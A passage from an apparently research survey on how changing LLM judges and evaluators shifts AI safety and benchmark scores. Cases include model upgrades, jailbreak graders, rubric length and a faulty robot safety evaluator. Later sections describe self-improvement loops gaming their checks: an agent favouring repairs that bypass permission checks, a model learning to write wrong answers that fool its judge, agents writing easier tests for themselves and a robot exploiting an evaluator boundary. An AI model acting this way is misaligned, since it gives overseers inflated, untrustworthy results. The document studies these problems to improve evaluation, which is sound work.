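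The second question is very demanding if taken literally. For every pair on which Zhang and Yang measured the noise, the two versions agreed with each other less than either agreed with itself. Qwen's rank correlation was 0.61 between versions, against 0.70 and 0.68 for repeated runs of the old and new versions. Under a literal reading, Qwen's old items therefore needed rescoring, but Zhang and Yang treat its change as mainly one of origin and calibrate instead. A team that adopts the audit will have to decide how much reordering it can tolerate.

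With the thresholds already fixed, Zhang and Yang then tested the audit on two hosted pairs: the two GPT versions, and a cheaper and a more capable DeepSeek model. The more capable DeepSeek model was 0.42 SD more lenient. The audit found no collapse in either pair and recommended calibration for both. The diagnosis held when they checked the GPT pair on the pool, but the anchors had understated the shift (0.45 SD instead of 0.73) and the disagreement at the pass mark (12.5% instead of 33%). The anchors had overstated the shift with Gemma, so they seem to indicate the kind of change more reliably than its size.

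The evidence for the audit is still thin. It rests on three upgrades and two hosted pairs, and Zhang and Yang formalised the thresholds after seeing part of the data. The judges scored research proposals on a numerical scale, not transcripts of unsafe behaviour. At least one threshold would need to change for safety testing, because when most transcripts are safe, a good yes-or-no judge gives most of them the same verdict. In that case, the tester would need to look at the verdicts on transcripts known to be harmful.

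The audit also does not show which judge is better. Of the six open judges, the new Gemma agreed best with the human reviewers' soundness ratings (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.29 to 0.35 for the others). But after correcting for noise, upgrading to it also changed the proposals' ranking more than any other upgrade did.

### Upgrades that go both ways

School essays show the same unpredictability. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve judges mark the same 977 Portuguese essays, written as practice for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on its scale of 0 to 1,000. The twelve included five pairs of older and newer models, and the average mark moved in all five:

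| Older → newer judge | Change in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 → Llama 4 | −71 |

Two successive upgrades of Claude Sonnet as the judge moved scores in opposite directions, and the second shift was three times as large as the first. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its marks would have fallen by 133 points even if its pupils wrote equally well in both. All the judges ran on one cloud platform, so the differences may partly reflect changes in how that platform served the models.

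A judge's correlation with human marks, the figure people usually consult when choosing one, would have given little warning because correlation ignores a constant shift. All twelve judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, although the harshest and the most lenient were 219 points apart on average. Marking the same 20 essays with both versions was a much better check and would reliably have caught four of the five changes. The smallest change needed about 100 essays.

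Sunkavalli also reworded the marking instructions. On the Portuguese essays, this hardly changed which judges were harsh and which were lenient (the rank correlation between the two wordings was 0.89). On a second set of essays, in English, the correlation was only 0.56.

Newer or larger judges are not reliably more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of the MiniMax model on four sets of items with known correct verdicts. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size brought a clear improvement, raising accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7% on LLMBar, a set of comparisons designed to mislead judges. On another set, the largest Qwen3 did no better than the smallest (76.9% against 77.9%). Between neighbouring MiniMax releases, accuracy differed by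 2.2 points at most, and none of nine tests found a significant difference.

Equal accuracy would not make the MiniMax releases interchangeable as judges in a safety test, because their mistakes could still produce very different rates of harmful transcripts. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 transcripts are harmful and that two judges each make 50 mistakes, so both are 95% accurate. If the first judge's mistakes are all harmful transcripts that it passes, the measured rate is 5%. If the second judge's mistakes are all harmless transcripts that it flags, the measured rate is 15%.

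The software that reads a judge's reply can also change scores. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by up to 32 points between the first round and the last. But when the software could not read a first-round reply, it recorded a vote for answer A, and it did not count how often this happened. Some of this gain may therefore have come from judges formatting their replies better in later rounds.

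### Attack success rates under different evaluators

The largest reported score changes in safety testing come from replacing one kind of evaluator with another. Garak is a widely used open-source scanner that sends a model attack prompts and reports the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the unwanted behaviour. Most of its built-in evaluators look for patterns in the text, such as stock refusal phrases. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran Garak against three models, then had a judge (the model Grok 4.1 with a general rubric) regrade the 23,000 responses.

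The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six of those. They differed most in "Misleading", on 97% of responses, and least in "Continuation", on 1.3%. Switching evaluators would therefore have nearly reversed some of the scanner's figures while leaving others almost unchanged.

To find out which evaluator was right, Erez and colleagues used a third model, GPT-5.2, as a reference. Its verdicts matched 93% of 200 labels assigned by the paper's first author. In the 22 unstable categories, Grok's verdicts matched the reference 89% of the time, and those of Garak's own evaluators matched it 72% of the time. But Garak's evaluators were more accurate in four of those categories, including one that tests whether a model repeats memorised text (88% against 79%). Replacing 17 of the evaluators gave slightly better results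 than replacing all of them.

Erez and colleagues also report that evaluator error could make an attack success rate up to 33 points too high or too low. This is the worst case, in which all of an evaluator's errors go the same way.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), reports a more extreme case. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse.) The paper tests attacks that put the request in a language with little training data. Their average success rate was 96.0% when a program searched the responses for keywords and 2.7% when a Qwen3 judge followed a published rubric. A likely reason is that keyword matching usually counts a response as a success unless it contains a known refusal phrase, so a garbled answer or a refusal in an unexpected language counts as harmful. A developer who switched from the first method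 to the second between releases could report that the weakness had almost disappeared without having changed the model.

In both of these comparisons, the model doing the grading changed along with the instructions. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) ran five published grading methods on the same underlying model, so that only the wording and procedure differed. On 400 responses with human labels, the methods' F1 scores (a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses) ranged from 81.2% to 92.5%. The lowest-scoring method, from the benchmark JailbreakBench, asks for a single overall verdict. The highest-scoring, JADES, breaks the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. The team that developed JADES also built this set of responses, which may have favoured it, but JADES also came first on a second set from another team.

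That second set had 330 responses, none of them outright refusals. From the accuracy figures that Mu reports, the JailbreakBench method misjudged 48 of them and JADES misjudged 16. Yet their attack success rates work out to about 26% and 23%, compared with 22% from the human labels, because false alarms and misses partly cancelled out. There is no reason to expect the same balance on the next model's responses, and if it changes, two evaluators that agreed on the baseline's rate will disagree on the candidate's.

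To test a statistical monitoring method that uses human-labelled anchors, Li imitated a silent change in a judge by rewording its instructions. Li kept the same model but told it to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when two seemed to fit.

### One rule among fifty-seven

Safety rubrics tend to get longer as developers discover new problems, and the added rules can change how a judge applies the old ones, even if nobody edits them. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 57 short rules simplified from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Six judges assessed 500 exchanges between a user and an AI against one rule at a time, in separate calls, and then against all 57 rules in a single call that required a verdict on every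 rule. Each call ran five times to average out noise.

Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules got significantly different verdicts when the judge saw one rule at a time than when it saw all 57 together. The judge was almost always more lenient when it saw the full list. In one exchange, a tired parent asked for a plain answer on whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old. The AI gave typical doses and said it would probably try melatonin for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violations when it saw all 57.

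Many of the largest shifts concerned style, such as "Be warm". But all six judges also became more lenient about an important safety rule, which forbids the model from pursuing objectives other than those it has been given. The judges interpreted the rules differently rather than making errors when combining their findings, since their overall verdicts nearly always matched their verdicts on individual rules in the same reply.

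Adding rules to a judge can easily skew a before-and-after comparison. Suppose a developer grades the baseline with 20 rules, then adds 37 more before testing the candidate. Even if the developer reports only the original 20, the candidate is likely to show fewer violations of them than the baseline did for the same behaviour. Switching from 57 separate calls to one, which saves a lot of money, would have a similar effect.

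Liao and colleagues also measured how often a judge's overall verdict on an exchange contradicted its verdicts on the individual rules. This happened in roughly 10% to 30% of exchanges with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57. Part of that rise may come from accumulated false alarms, because the comparison treats an exchange as a violation if any of the separate calls finds one. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per call, 57 independent calls would wrongly flag 44% of harmless exchanges. The rule-by-rule results don't have this problem, so they are stronger evidence of leniency.

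Which reading is correct is a separate question. Lawyers are supposed to interpret a provision alongside the provisions around it, and a judge given only "Be concise" may fault a long answer that another rule required. Liao and colleagues accept this but object that a judge given all the rules weighs them against each other out of view, so a rule meant to be absolute can become one consideration among many.

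Attempts to make judges more consistent had mixed results. Compared with a plain prompt, requiring a verdict on each rule before the overall verdict made three judges more consistent and two less so. Ranking the rules by importance also made three judges more consistent and two less so. Training was more effective. It reduced the inconsistency of one judge, Gemma 4, from 71% to 38% on exchanges not used in the training. Rewriting the rules to specify which ones take priority also helped.

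### A hosted judge in May and June

In the GPT-4o case from the previous section, a strong effect in May 2026 fell to exactly zero in June under the same dated model name, but there is only weak evidence that OpenAI updated the model without announcing it.

In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, an AI agent chose among eleven approaches to a task, GPT-4o compared the resulting answers with answers from a standard approach, and the agent shifted towards the approaches that won. The reported effect was how far earlier practice on one kind of task changed the agent's preferences on another. The agent wrote new answers in each run, so more than the judge could vary between May and June.

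The requests also went through a reseller, which could have changed how the judge handled them. The effect was exactly zero in all eight runs, as would be expected if the judge's replies had stopped reaching the agent in usable form. A judge that scored somewhat differently would be less likely to give this result, because the agent's choices are partly random and would normally produce some nonzero effect.

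The most damaging evidence in the same paper comes from five runs on 27 June through a different reseller. They used the same model name and again showed a strong effect (1.254 on average, against 1.176 in May). If OpenAI changed the model between May and June, then either it changed the model back by 27 June or the two resellers were serving different versions. The paper describes a run through the second reseller as a completed replication on the official service, but says elsewhere that nobody attempted such a replication.

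Something between the experimenter and the judge probably changed in June, and an update by OpenAI is only one possible cause. Sending a fixed set of answers through both resellers and directly to OpenAI on the same day could have narrowed down the cause. This is a good reason to record how a judge was accessed as well as its name.

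## A worked case in which two evaluators rank the same robot runs in opposite order

Nobody outside OpenAI could inspect GPT-4o to find out what had changed between May and June, but when an evaluator's code is public, an investigator can run both versions and find the lines that changed the results. Jiang (2026), in *Rewarding Success as Risk*, did this for a robot safety leaderboard and found that an update to the evaluator had reversed the ranking of two models on the same runs.

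The leaderboard belongs to VLA-Arena, a set of 170 simulated tasks from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) at Peking University. It tests vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements for a robot arm. Five of its eleven task suites concern safety, and each suite has three difficulty levels, L0 to L2. For the safety suites, the leaderboard gives both a success rate and a safety cost. Both are needed because, as Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeVLA-Bench*, a robot can reach its goal while pressing too hard on something or disturbing the objects around it.

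Two of the models are π₀ (pi-zero), from Physical Intelligence, and SmolVLA, a small model from Hugging Face. In the results that Zhang and colleagues published with version 1.0.0 of their software, π₀ succeeded in 92% of episodes on the easiest level of the DynamicObstacles suite, with an average cost of 6.0. SmolVLA succeeded in 32%, with an average cost of 2.1. A lower cost is supposed to mean a safer robot, so SmolVLA looked safer than π₀, though it succeeded less often.

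### How the cost adds up

Each task has a list of unsafe conditions, such as the gripper touching an obstacle or an object falling over. The evaluator adds 10 points each time it detects one. It checks for contact at every step, so a robot that leans on an obstacle for 20 steps can add 200 points. It checks for fallen objects only once, at the end of the episode.

An episode ends when the robot succeeds or uses all 300 steps. The older evaluator, which Jiang calls the "released" one, checked for fallen objects only if the robot had succeeded, so it did not penalize a robot that knocked objects over and then ran out of steps.

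The fall check was also faulty. It compared an object's final pose (its position and orientation) with a stored pose, which was often not the one the object had started in. In DynamicObstacles, the software placed each object at random, stored that pose, and then loaded the task's fixed starting scene without updating the stored pose. A teapot could stand upright and untouched for the whole episode and still count as fallen because it was turned 90 degrees from its stored pose. The code also mixed up the orders in which two software libraries list the four numbers that describe a rotation, which lowered the turn needed to count as a fall from about 29 degrees to about 11.

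StaticObstacles had a different fault. Its object files put the underside of each object about 6 cm too low. The software therefore stored a height about 7 cm above where the object came to rest, and the check counted any drop over 5 cm as a fall. Jiang calculated the expected drop for three objects from the files alone, and the results matched the simulation to within a tenth of a millimetre.

### A robot that never moves

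To separate the check from anything a robot might do, Jiang ran a "null policy", a robot that stays still. Any fall that the evaluator reports is then almost certainly its own mistake. Jiang tried this on every suite and level that uses the fall check, with 130 trials of each task, and gave both versions of the evaluator the same scenes:

| Objects | Object-trials | Judged fallen by released evaluator | Judged fallen by current evaluator |
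|---|---|---|---|
| Teapots (DynamicObstacles) | 1,560 | 1,352 | 0 |
| Mugs (DynamicObstacles) | 1,560 | 0 | 0 |
| All objects in StaticObstacles | 1,950 | 1,950 | 0 |
| All objects in HazardAvoidance | 650 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5,720 | 3,303 | 0 |

An object-trial is one object in one trial, and the 1,950 in StaticObstacles come from 15 objects. The mugs were not wrongly marked as fallen because their stored poses happened to match their starting poses. The counts of fallen objects were the same at the start of the trial and 150 steps later, so the released evaluator marked the affected objects as fallen before a robot had time to touch them.

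The motionless robot would have avoided these penalties because it never succeeds. A working robot received a penalty each time it succeeded, an average of 6.85 points on DynamicObstacles L0 and 20 points on StaticObstacles L2, so the better a model was at its tasks, the more dangerous it looked. Jiang rechecked earlier runs of π₀ and SmolVLA on DynamicObstacles L0 and found that all the fall penalties on successful episodes were false, since the objects had moved less than a centimetre.

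Trivial policies can expose other weak safety scores just as easily. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model judges whether recorded agent episodes are unsafe. Answering "unsafe" every time earns an F1 score of 0.690, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models they tested.

The current evaluator, in use since July 2026, counts an object as fallen only if it tilts by more than 30 degrees. The code still contains the wrong stored poses, but they don't affect a test of tilt. The evaluator's perfect result on the motionless robot rules out only this kind of false alarm, because a check that never reported a fall would have got the same result. The new rule would also miss an object that drops off a table and lands upright.

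### The same runs, scored twice

Jiang then compared π₀ and SmolVLA on DynamicObstacles L0, using 500 episodes of π₀ and 600 of SmolVLA. Every episode had the same starting state and the same sequence of actions under both evaluators, so only the scoring differed. The average costs per episode were:

| | Success rate | Released evaluator | Current evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 89% | 6.36 | 1.08 |
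| SmolVLA | 36% | 3.92 | 15.30 |
| π₀ minus SmolVLA | | +2.44 | −14.22 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the two differences are far from zero (1.79 to 3.08, and −16.22 to −12.28).

Filling in the earlier two-by-two table with real numbers gives an interaction of −16.66 points, larger in magnitude than either difference. A team that replaced SmolVLA with π₀ would have reported a less safe robot if it used the released evaluator for both models, and a much safer one if it used the current evaluator for both. The revision lowered π₀'s cost by 5.28 points and raised SmolVLA's by 11.38, so no constant converts one set of costs into the other.

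Splitting the episodes by outcome shows where the costs come from:

| Average cost per episode | Released evaluator | Current evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| π₀, 447 successes | 7.08 | 0.39 |
| π₀, 53 failures | 0.34 | 6.96 |
| SmolVLA, 216 successes | 10.23 | 0.36 |
| SmolVLA, 384 failures | 0.37 | 23.71 |

Under the released evaluator, nearly all the cost comes from successful runs. SmolVLA had a higher cost per success than π₀, probably because more of its successes were on tasks with teapots. But π₀ succeeded so much more often that its average cost across all runs was higher. Without the cost added for falls, the difference between the two models shrinks from +2.44 to −0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero.

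The fall bug therefore explains why π₀ looked worse than SmolVLA before the revision, but repairing only the fall check would have left the two models about level. SmolVLA looked much worse afterwards mainly because the revision also changed how the evaluator detects contact with the gripper, which raised the average contact penalty for SmolVLA's failed episodes from 0.31 points to 19.03. The current evaluator also penalizes falls when the robot fails, which accounts for another 2.75 points of the gap. Someone who read only that the developers had fixed a bug could not have known that most of the new gap came from other changes.

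### Predictions made in advance

Anyone who compares enough pairs of models will find some reversals by chance. In the first comparison, Jiang excluded one model that didn't work properly, which left 24 pairs with clearly different costs. Only two reversals met Jiang's criteria, both on DynamicObstacles L0. Even for π₀ and SmolVLA, the evidence was borderline, because the confidence interval for the released evaluator just included zero. Jiang found the faulty stored poses while investigating why the fall charges varied so much.

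The figures above come from a second, preregistered test, meaning that Jiang fixed the plan before collecting the data. The test used new random seeds and had two conditions for success. SmolVLA's cost had to be at least a point higher than π₀'s under the current evaluator, and π₀'s cost had to be higher than SmolVLA's under the released evaluator on the same runs. The results met both conditions. The order under the current evaluator also stayed the same under three other ways of adding up the cost, including a rate per step and a cap on each episode.

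The result applies only to the five tasks in that level. If they are treated as a sample from a larger population of similar tasks, neither evaluator's difference is statistically significant (t = 1.49 and −2.13, where significance with five tasks requires |t| of about 2.78). Most of the gap under the released evaluator came from the two tasks with teapots.

Jiang also tested whether the motionless robot's results could predict the penalties that working robots would receive. On the next level up, DynamicObstacles L1, those results implied a false penalty of about 17 points for each success on a teapot task. Jiang registered that prediction, then ran π₀, SmolVLA and a third model, OpenVLA-OFT, on new seeds. The actual fall penalties were 1.07, 1.02 and 1.06 times the predicted ones, and no failed episode received a fall penalty. A success can lose at most 20 points for falls, which limited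 the ratio to about 1.17, so the test mainly checked that the penalties were not much smaller than predicted.

Jiang was less successful at predicting which model would have the higher cost. Of five forecasts made with at least 80% confidence, two came true and three remained undecided. The order of π₀ and SmolVLA reversed again (+3.53 under the released evaluator, −10.82 under the current one). But Jiang had given the positive sign only a 53% chance, and many of the runs no longer matched action for action, so Jiang doesn't claim a second confirmed reversal.

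### A fingerprint in the published scores

The leaderboard did not record which version of the evaluator had produced each entry. Jiang used another fault in the released evaluator to narrow this down from the published numbers. In the StatePreservation suite at level L1, one of the unsafe conditions was always true, and the evaluator counted it once, when the robot succeeded. Every success therefore had a cost of exactly 10 points and every failure had a cost of zero, so the average cost had to be 10 times the success rate.

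The pattern is easy to see in the table that Zhang and colleagues published:

| Model | Success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.66 | 6.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.76 | 7.6 |
| π₀ | 0.64 | 6.4 |
| π₀-FAST | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| UniVLA | 0.76 | 7.6 |
| SmolVLA | 0.18 | 1.8 |

The cost column adds no information about safety at all, since anyone could compute it from the success rate.

On the leaderboard that Jiang audited, 26 of 30 entries fit this equation to within rounding. This is strong circumstantial evidence that the released evaluator produced them, although another evaluator could in principle produce the same numbers. The released evaluator has had 14 versions, and the match doesn't identify which one produced an entry, but this hardly matters here because the fall check is identical in all of them.

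Estimating how many published rankings are wrong is harder, because the leaderboard doesn't provide results for individual episodes. Jiang worked out the range of false charges compatible with each entry's success rate. On DynamicObstacles L0, false charges made up about three-quarters of the average entry's cost, and six pairs of entries would change order for any values in their ranges. Using a single best guess for each entry raises the number to 93, but the six are much safer to rely on.

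When Jiang wrote in November 2026, anyone who installed VLA-Arena with the standard Python command still got the old, faulty fall check, and 14 of the 18 public copies of the code on GitHub still contained it. *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had already offered a partial workaround. It used StaticObstacles to test a training method and reported a second cost that leaves out whatever was already present at the start of an episode, but it did not examine the fall check or the differences between versions.

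The developers labelled their July revision "Bug fix (non-breaking change which fixes an issue)". Existing programs still ran afterwards, which is what programmers normally mean by non-breaking, but costs from before and after were no longer comparable. The developers did not document the changes to the unsafe conditions. In early November a user reported that π₀'s cost differed across four official versions of the code. Jiang recommends that leaderboards publish an evaluator version card with their scores, which would have made the fingerprint unnecessary.

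Faults of this kind are common in robot benchmarks. *Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 22 bugs in seven benchmarks that measure success rather than safety. On one task, fixing the bugs moved the original model from last place to first, ahead of three faster variants of itself.

### Whether the new order is right

The older evaluator was the defective one here, so keeping it for comparability would have preserved the error. But Jiang does not treat either order as a validated safety ranking, even the current evaluator's, in which π₀ is far safer than SmolVLA.

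One reason is that the current evaluator's costs depend heavily on failure, much as the old ones depended on success. A failed episode runs for the full 300 steps, about three times as long as a typical successful one, so contact costs have more time to build up. When the two models succeeded, their costs were nearly equal. Episode length explains only part of the difference, since SmolVLA's failures also had more than three times the cost per step of π₀'s. Many of the new costs correspond to real events. In 79% of the SmolVLA episodes where only the current evaluator recorded a contact cost, an obstacle moved more than 2 cm or tilted by at least 30 degrees, against 6% in a comparison set. SmolVLA does seem to knock into things when it fails, but neither version of the code can be used to decide how much that should count against it, compared with damage done during a success.

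Jiang had planned to have people judge whether the events that the evaluator flags are unsafe, but used two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 instead. Where the two evaluators disagreed about a piece of a run, the copies agreed more often with the current evaluator. The result was inconclusive on the main question, which was whether people would call at least a tenth of the flagged events safe. The two copies also tended to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is little more informative than one copy's judgment.

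## When the evaluator changes together with the candidate

Nothing suggests that the revision of VLA-Arena's evaluator depended on π₀ or SmolVLA. It happened to favour π₀, and a different revision might have favoured SmolVLA. In a coupled change, the change of evaluator depends on the change of candidate, for example because the new model does the grading or because developers rewrote the rubric after reading the new model's failures. The errors then tend to favour the candidate instead of falling either way by chance.

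The interaction formula shows why. For each behaviour, it multiplies the change in how often the system shows that behaviour by the change in how the judge marks it, then adds up the products. If the judge changed for unrelated reasons, some products are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel. But if the new judge is more lenient about whatever the candidate does more often, and stricter only about things the candidate has stopped doing, every product is negative and makes the candidate look safer.

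The difference between errors that go either way and errors that all favour the newer model grows over a series of releases. Suppose each of ten releases adds an evaluator error of one percentage point. If each error is equally likely to go either way, the total after ten releases is typically about 3 points. If all ten favour the newer model, the total is 10 points, which the developer's chart wrongly shows as steady progress.

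### The evaluator inside an improvement loop

Coupling is most direct in recursive self-improvement, where an AI system helps to produce its own next version. Gong and colleagues describe one round of this process with a system S, an updater U and an evaluator J. In simplified notation:

1. U uses the system's recent experience X to propose a set of changes, D = U(S, X).
2. J guides the choice of one change from the set, Δ = Select(D; J).
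3. The loop applies it, which gives the next system, S′ = F(S, Δ).

The evaluator therefore influences both which system exists in the next round and how that system scores. This creates a problem even if J never changes. Suppose a coding agent's evaluator rewards finished tasks and ignores permissions. It will keep favouring repairs that bypass a permission check, and the agent may store such a repair as a skill and reuse it for months. Gong and colleagues call this selection distortion, as opposed to evaluator drift. Rescoring old records would not reveal selection distortion.

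To measure how far selection favours risky changes, they compare the average risk of the chosen changes with that of all the proposals:

shift = Σ p(k)·r(k) − Σ q(k)·r(k).

Here r(k) is the risk after applying proposal k, measured by a fixed reference evaluator outside the loop. The weight q(k) is the proposal's share of everything proposed, and p(k) is its share after selection. In the paper's example, two equally weighted proposals have harmful-action rates of 0.10 and 0.30, so the average is 0.20. A loop that always chooses the second has a shift of +0.10. Always choosing the first would give −0.10, and choosing at random would give zero on average. The calculation requires the loop to keep its rejected proposals, and it doesn't explain why the updater made a risky proposal.

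When a program uses evaluation results to revise an agent, one bad label can make the agent worse, whereas in a single evaluation it would only produce one wrong number. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that correctly flagged missing tax clauses in documents. A corrupted label made this look like a false alarm, so the program optimising the agent's instructions deleted the rules on tax compliance. The agent's score went up even though its work got worse.

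### The new model as its own judge

Self-rewarding training, which Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, deliberately uses the same model as candidate and judge. A language model answers a set of prompts, scores its own answers and trains on the ones it scored highest. The updated model then both answers and scores in the next round. In a later variant, meta-rewarding training, the model also judges its own judgments so that its grading improves along with its answers. Both methods need far fewer human labels than ordinary preference training.

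A developer who replaces last year's judge with the newly released model risks giving that model a small advantage over its predecessor. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models tend to prefer outputs like their own, and that the better a model recognises its own text, the stronger this preference is.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured how large the error can become when a model trains on its own verdicts. A small Qwen3 model answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged its answers without seeing the solutions, and trained to prefer the accepted answers over the rejected ones. Zhou used the solutions only to check the results. On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%.

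The judge's standards had barely changed. Zhou gave the original judge wrong answers from before and after the model's training, and the judge accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. The model had learned to write wrong answers that convinced the judge, so the inflation is mostly selection distortion, and freezing the judge would not have prevented it. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the inflation disappeared and accuracy rose by 3 points.

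The experiment deliberately made the overstatement large by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered, which kept its accuracy low. The overstatement can't exceed the error rate, because a judge can wrongly accept only wrong answers. When the model could reason first and got 76% to 88% right, the overstatement was 9 to 13 points. In a safety test, the limit is the true rate of harmful responses. If a candidate gives harmful responses 8% of the time, wrong acceptances can raise its score by at most 8 points, but an 8-point increase would hide every harmful response the test was meant to find.

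A judge that learns alongside the model it grades can become more accurate. In *J-Zero* (2026), such a judge's accuracy on an outside benchmark rose from 92.6% to 94.0%, with most of the gain on difficult comparisons, where a judge is most likely to prefer a polished but flawed answer. However, the benchmark consists of fixed pairs of answers, so it can't be used to tell whether the judge became too lenient with the model it was training.

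### Judges that learn from their own verdicts

Some loops retrain a separate judge on material it has labelled itself. In *Keep or Roll Back?*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied this in simulated driving and robot manipulation. They also scored every generation with a second judge hidden from the loop.

In the driving experiments, the loop's judge predicted a score between 0 and 1 for each planned path. One version of the judge was retrained on true scores and the other on its own preferences. After the first round, the loop's reported gain exceeded the hidden judge's figure by 0.045 with the version trained on true scores and by 0.095 with the version trained on its own preferences. With the latter, the loop accepted one new driving model in each of three runs. In Boston, a city absent from the training data, all three drove worse than the models they replaced.

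The judge's errors explain only part of that gap. In control runs, the driving models improved on the camera frames that the loop used to test them, but they got worse in Boston and on unseen recordings from the training cities. Even a judge that made no mistakes on the loop's own data would have accepted 8 of these 15 models.

The robot manipulation results suggest that retraining the judge is sometimes a minor factor. When Huang and colleagues repeated the decisions with a judge frozen before the loop began, only 7 of 114 changed, and no run ended up with a different model. Yet the judge did make errors. In one generation it accepted 65 of 196 failures, in a run where the robot often held the object at the edge of the basket, which looks like success. In another run, the judge was retrained on examples that happened to include no failures, and it then missed the next model's failures.

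Coupled errors can also count against the candidate. In the driving experiments, the retrained judges became too pessimistic in later rounds. In a separate loop designed to produce real improvements, the learned judge accepted only one of the 11 first-round gains that the hidden judge confirmed.

There is also evidence that retraining the judge can improve training. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) reports on RLER, a method that refits its judge to the robot's latest attempts between rounds. On two tasks with real robot arms, it raised success rates to 84% and 86%, 8 to 12 points above the same method with a fixed judge. But retraining complicates a before-and-after comparison, because the candidate's own behaviour helped to set the retrained judge's standards.

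### Repairing the test that the candidate failed

People can create the same coupling without any automated loop. When a candidate fails a safety test, its developers read the failures and find that some were caused by errors in the test. They correct the rubric and run the test again. Even if every correction is right, the comparison can be biased, because developers usually look for errors in the test only after a bad result.

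Suppose the baseline and the candidate each behave harmfully in 80 of 1,000 episodes. For each system, the judge misses 20 of these and wrongly flags 20 harmless episodes, so it reports 8% for both. The developers review the candidate's 80 flagged episodes, find the 20 false alarms and fix the rubric. They don't review the 920 episodes that passed, so they don't find the 20 harmful ones the judge missed. The candidate now scores 6% and looks two percentage points safer than the baseline, which still has its old score of 8%.

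Rescoring the baseline with the corrected rubric helps but may not remove all the bias, because the developers fixed the false alarms that the candidate triggered, and the baseline may have triggered different ones. In a fairer review, reviewers would check flagged and passed episodes from both systems without knowing which system produced each episode.

No one seems to have directly measured how much changing the evaluator together with the candidate distorts safety scores. People do sometimes make frequent repairs to the system under development, as opposed to its tests. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a robotics project in which people repaired the software that coordinates the model's tools and actions about twice for every new skill the development loop accepted. The robot never completed the target task in 123 rounds. The evaluator for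 reaching movements used a spherical boundary, and the robot had learned to stop exactly on its surface.

### Loops that write their own tests

If an automated loop can edit its own tests, it can raise its score by making the tests easier. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because the loop keeps whatever scores well, including easier tests. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports that agents that wrote their own tests could improve their test results without improving the program they deployed. Weaker agents often overwrote useful strategies but still passed their own easy tests.

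Control over the acceptance rule is even more serious. Gong and colleagues point out that one unsafe skill affects the tasks that use it, whereas a weaker rule for admitting skills affects every later update. They argue that a proposed change to an evaluator or update procedure should need approval from an authority that the change cannot modify or replace.

One compromise is to let the evaluator change only at set times. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), evaluators evolve together with the agents they score, but each evaluator stays fixed during a stage of the search. According to Chen and colleagues, the system also checks every replacement evaluator against fixed labels or objective results. Its coding agents outperformed an earlier method on two benchmarks.

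The results were weaker where no program could check the answer. A panel that included the system's own evolved grader scored the mathematical proofs. With that grader removed from the panel, the evolved prover scored 4.03, about the same as the 4.08 for a system designed by people.

### What self-improvement studies check

Chen and colleagues also surveyed how often researchers test for such problems. They searched the preprint server arXiv for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants up to 17 October 2026, and found 173 records. Of these, 114 described and evaluated a working loop, and 90 of the 114 called their own system recursively self-improving.

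An AI assistant read each paper and filled in a coding form. A human coder then independently coded a random sample of 30 papers, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements without knowing which answer came from whom. The third reader sided with the human in 174 of them. Because people checked only part of the assistant's work, the figures from the human-coded sample are a useful check on the census:

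| Among studies that call their system self-improving | All 90 | Human-coded sample (22) |
|---|---|---|
| Tested the final system on tasks never used for selection | 60% | 45% |
| Ran the whole loop at least twice and checked the results outside it | 22% | 14% |

The assistant was probably too generous about the first item. In 14 of the 90 studies, the system changed its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and 8 of those studies reported no fixed outside reference for the changes. These counts cover only what the papers report, so researchers may have run checks they did not write up.

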